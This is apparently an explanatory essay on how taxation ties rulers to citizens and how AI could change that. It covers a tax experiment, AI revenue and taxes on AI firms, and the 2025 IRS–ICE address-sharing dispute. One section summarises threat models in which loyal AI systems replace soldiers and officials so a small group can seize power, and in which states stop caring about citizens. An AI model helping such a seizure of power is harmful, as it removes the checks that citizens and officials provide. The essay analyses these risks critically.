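This is strong evidence that a tax campaign can lead people to make demands, but it isn't evidence that rulers give in to them. The effect may also fade. ICTD points out that many residents were facing the tax for the first time, so the experiment can't show what happens once people are used to it.

The way the government collected the tax may also have mattered. A collector at the door is hard to ignore, but workers may never notice tax that their employer deducts. Most people in the taxed neighbourhoods didn't pay, so part of the rise in participation may have come from seeing the state ask for money. If so, participation might rise less when software collects the tax. The experiment couldn't test this because nobody in Kananga had the tax deducted automatically.

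### What if AI replaces the taxpayers too?

A ruler who automates the taxation of wages still depends on people working. If workers hate the ruler, they can strike, emigrate or do as little as possible, and revenue will fall however well the software works. Several recent works on AI consider what would happen if rulers no longer needed these workers.

Today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI systems better than top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyberattacks could replace many of these people, and that leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves. A small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power, most likely the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military official. An AI auditor that obeyed only the president would never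 quietly stop looking for unpaid tax, but the president would still need employers and banks to hand over the money.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a coup. As AI replaces human work, the state gets more of its revenue from AI and less from people's wages. It then loses less money if its citizens are sick, badly educated or on strike, so it has less reason to respond to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI revenue with oil revenue, and predict that governments and companies that depend on AI revenue will stop investing in people because the investment no longer earns a return.

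The dispute over oil also applies to both arguments. Both depend on revenue being the main reason that governments care about people, but pensioners in many democracies pay little income tax and are still among the most powerful groups of voters. A government that can lose an election has to care about people who bring in no money. The arguments are therefore more convincing when applied to rulers who already cannot be voted out than as explanations of why elections would stop working.

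*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario for assuming that AI will keep advancing while people lose power. But AI needs chips, electricity and data centres. If a country's economy or politics broke down along the way, its government might not get the AI revenue that was supposed to replace its taxpayers.

### A few large taxpayers

Economists have begun to study how a state would raise money if AI did most of the work. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* describes two stages. At first, people lose their wages but still buy things, so taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue. Later, AI systems may use a growing share of the economy's resources themselves. Taxes on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and the state might have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, has an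 unpaid advisory role at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

Such a state could need very few tax officials. Suppose five AI firms pay 60% of all tax in equal shares. A small team could monitor all five, and officials would not have to pursue small taxpayers such as plumbers. But if one firm left the country and its customers went with it, the government would lose 12% of its tax revenue.

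No single worker has that kind of power. In Bates and Lien's model, parts of the private sector can gain control over policy when the government needs their money. These firms would be an extreme case, so the ruler would still have to bargain, but mostly with five firms.

How much the firms could demand depends on what they can move. They can quickly transfer software and the rights to it abroad, and can shift profits through the prices they charge their own subsidiaries. They cannot move data centres and power stations. A tax on electricity, computing or local sales would therefore be easier to collect and harder to escape than a tax on profits. A ruler might also seize a firm, as governments have seized oil companies, though the firm's engineers might not stay to run it.

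*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A computer can count tokens, so the tax could be highly automated. However, the more money it raised, the more the state would depend on AI firms, which is the dependence the paper warns about.

### What happened when IRS officials refused?

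Tax officials can also limit a ruler, because they know where people live, what they earn and who employs them, and they can refuse to hand this information to other parts of the government. In 2025 the Trump administration wanted the IRS to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which deports people. After President Nixon's abuses of tax records, Congress had barred the IRS from sharing such data with other agencies except under strict conditions. ICE could request an address for certain criminal investigations, but not just to find people to deport.

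CNN's *Acting IRS commissioner resigning after agency reaches data sharing deal* reports that several senior officials refused to sign the agreement because they doubted it was legal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signed it himself in April. Several IRS leaders also left because of the disputes.

| Time in 2025 | Official | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Doug O'Donnell, acting commissioner | Refused to sign a data-sharing agreement | Retired soon afterwards |
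| By April | The acting chief lawyer | Refused to provide the data | Returned to his old job, and Andrew De Mello replaced him |
| April | Melanie Krause, acting commissioner | Learned the final terms of the agreement from the news | Resigned, partly because of it |
| June | Andrew De Mello, acting chief lawyer | Refused to release 7.3 million addresses | Lost the job two days later |
| August | Billy Long, commissioner | His agency refused to tell the White House which people on a list had claimed a tax credit | Lost the job within hours |

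*IRS Head, Privacy Chief to Quit After Immigration Data Deal* (Slowey, 2025) reports that the privacy chief, the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer also left in April. Not all the departures were protests. Krause had other reasons to leave, and The Washington Post's sources for *IRS, White House clashed over immigrants’ data before tax chief was ousted* (2025) didn't know whether the dispute had contributed to Long's removal.

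De Mello's case is the clearest. The administration had chosen him because it expected him to be more cooperative than the lawyer he replaced. But *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro 2025) reports that he found ICE had not given the required written assurance that each person was under criminal investigation. While the lawyers objected, IRS engineers kept building a program to supply addresses automatically. One engineer who reviewed the plans warned that it was very likely to give out wrong addresses.

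In late June, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. If an official had spent ten minutes checking each request, the work would have taken more than 100 people a full year. The IRS used software instead and gave ICE 47,289 records by August.

The software checked addresses poorly. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) explains that ICE had to supply an address for each person, but the program only checked that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postcode. It accepted "failed to provide" followed by a made-up postcode, as well as a five-digit house number with no postcode. Yet it could reject a genuine match because one agency had written "Avenue" and the other "Ave". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the records it shared had incomplete or insufficient addresses.

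Private groups and trade unions sued the IRS. In November 2025 a federal judge barred it from sharing more data unless it strictly followed the law, and in February 2026 the judge said the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). An appeals court upheld the block in September 2026. It objected most strongly to the IRS accepting requests without real addresses, and also criticised the automated review of millions of records with no individual checks (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The same appeals court had refused to block the agreement itself in a separate case, so the main legal problem was how the IRS had carried it out.

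The officials who refused delayed the data sharing by some months, and the courts later agreed with some of their objections. But the administration could replace a lawyer in two days, and it needed only a few engineers for the rest of the work. Brookings' *The IRS faces unprecedented leadership turnover* (2025) warns that losing so many leaders weakened the protection of taxpayers' data. The courts stopped the sharing, but they could do so only because the administration obeyed them. ICE and its parent department also agreed not to use the data they already had while the cases continued.

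A program could check legal requirements more carefully than this one did, for example by rejecting any request that didn't name a real address and a criminal investigation. But whoever controls the program can remove that check, and a program can't resign or talk to reporters as an official could.

The dispute may also cost the government revenue. Undocumented immigrants pay tens of billions of dollars a year in tax, many of them using a taxpayer number that the IRS issues to people who can't get a Social Security number. The IRS had long encouraged them to file, but Slowey notes that fear of how it might use their data could make them less willing. TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026) reports that ICE and its parent department have since tried to get these numbers from private companies, which critics call a way round the court orders.
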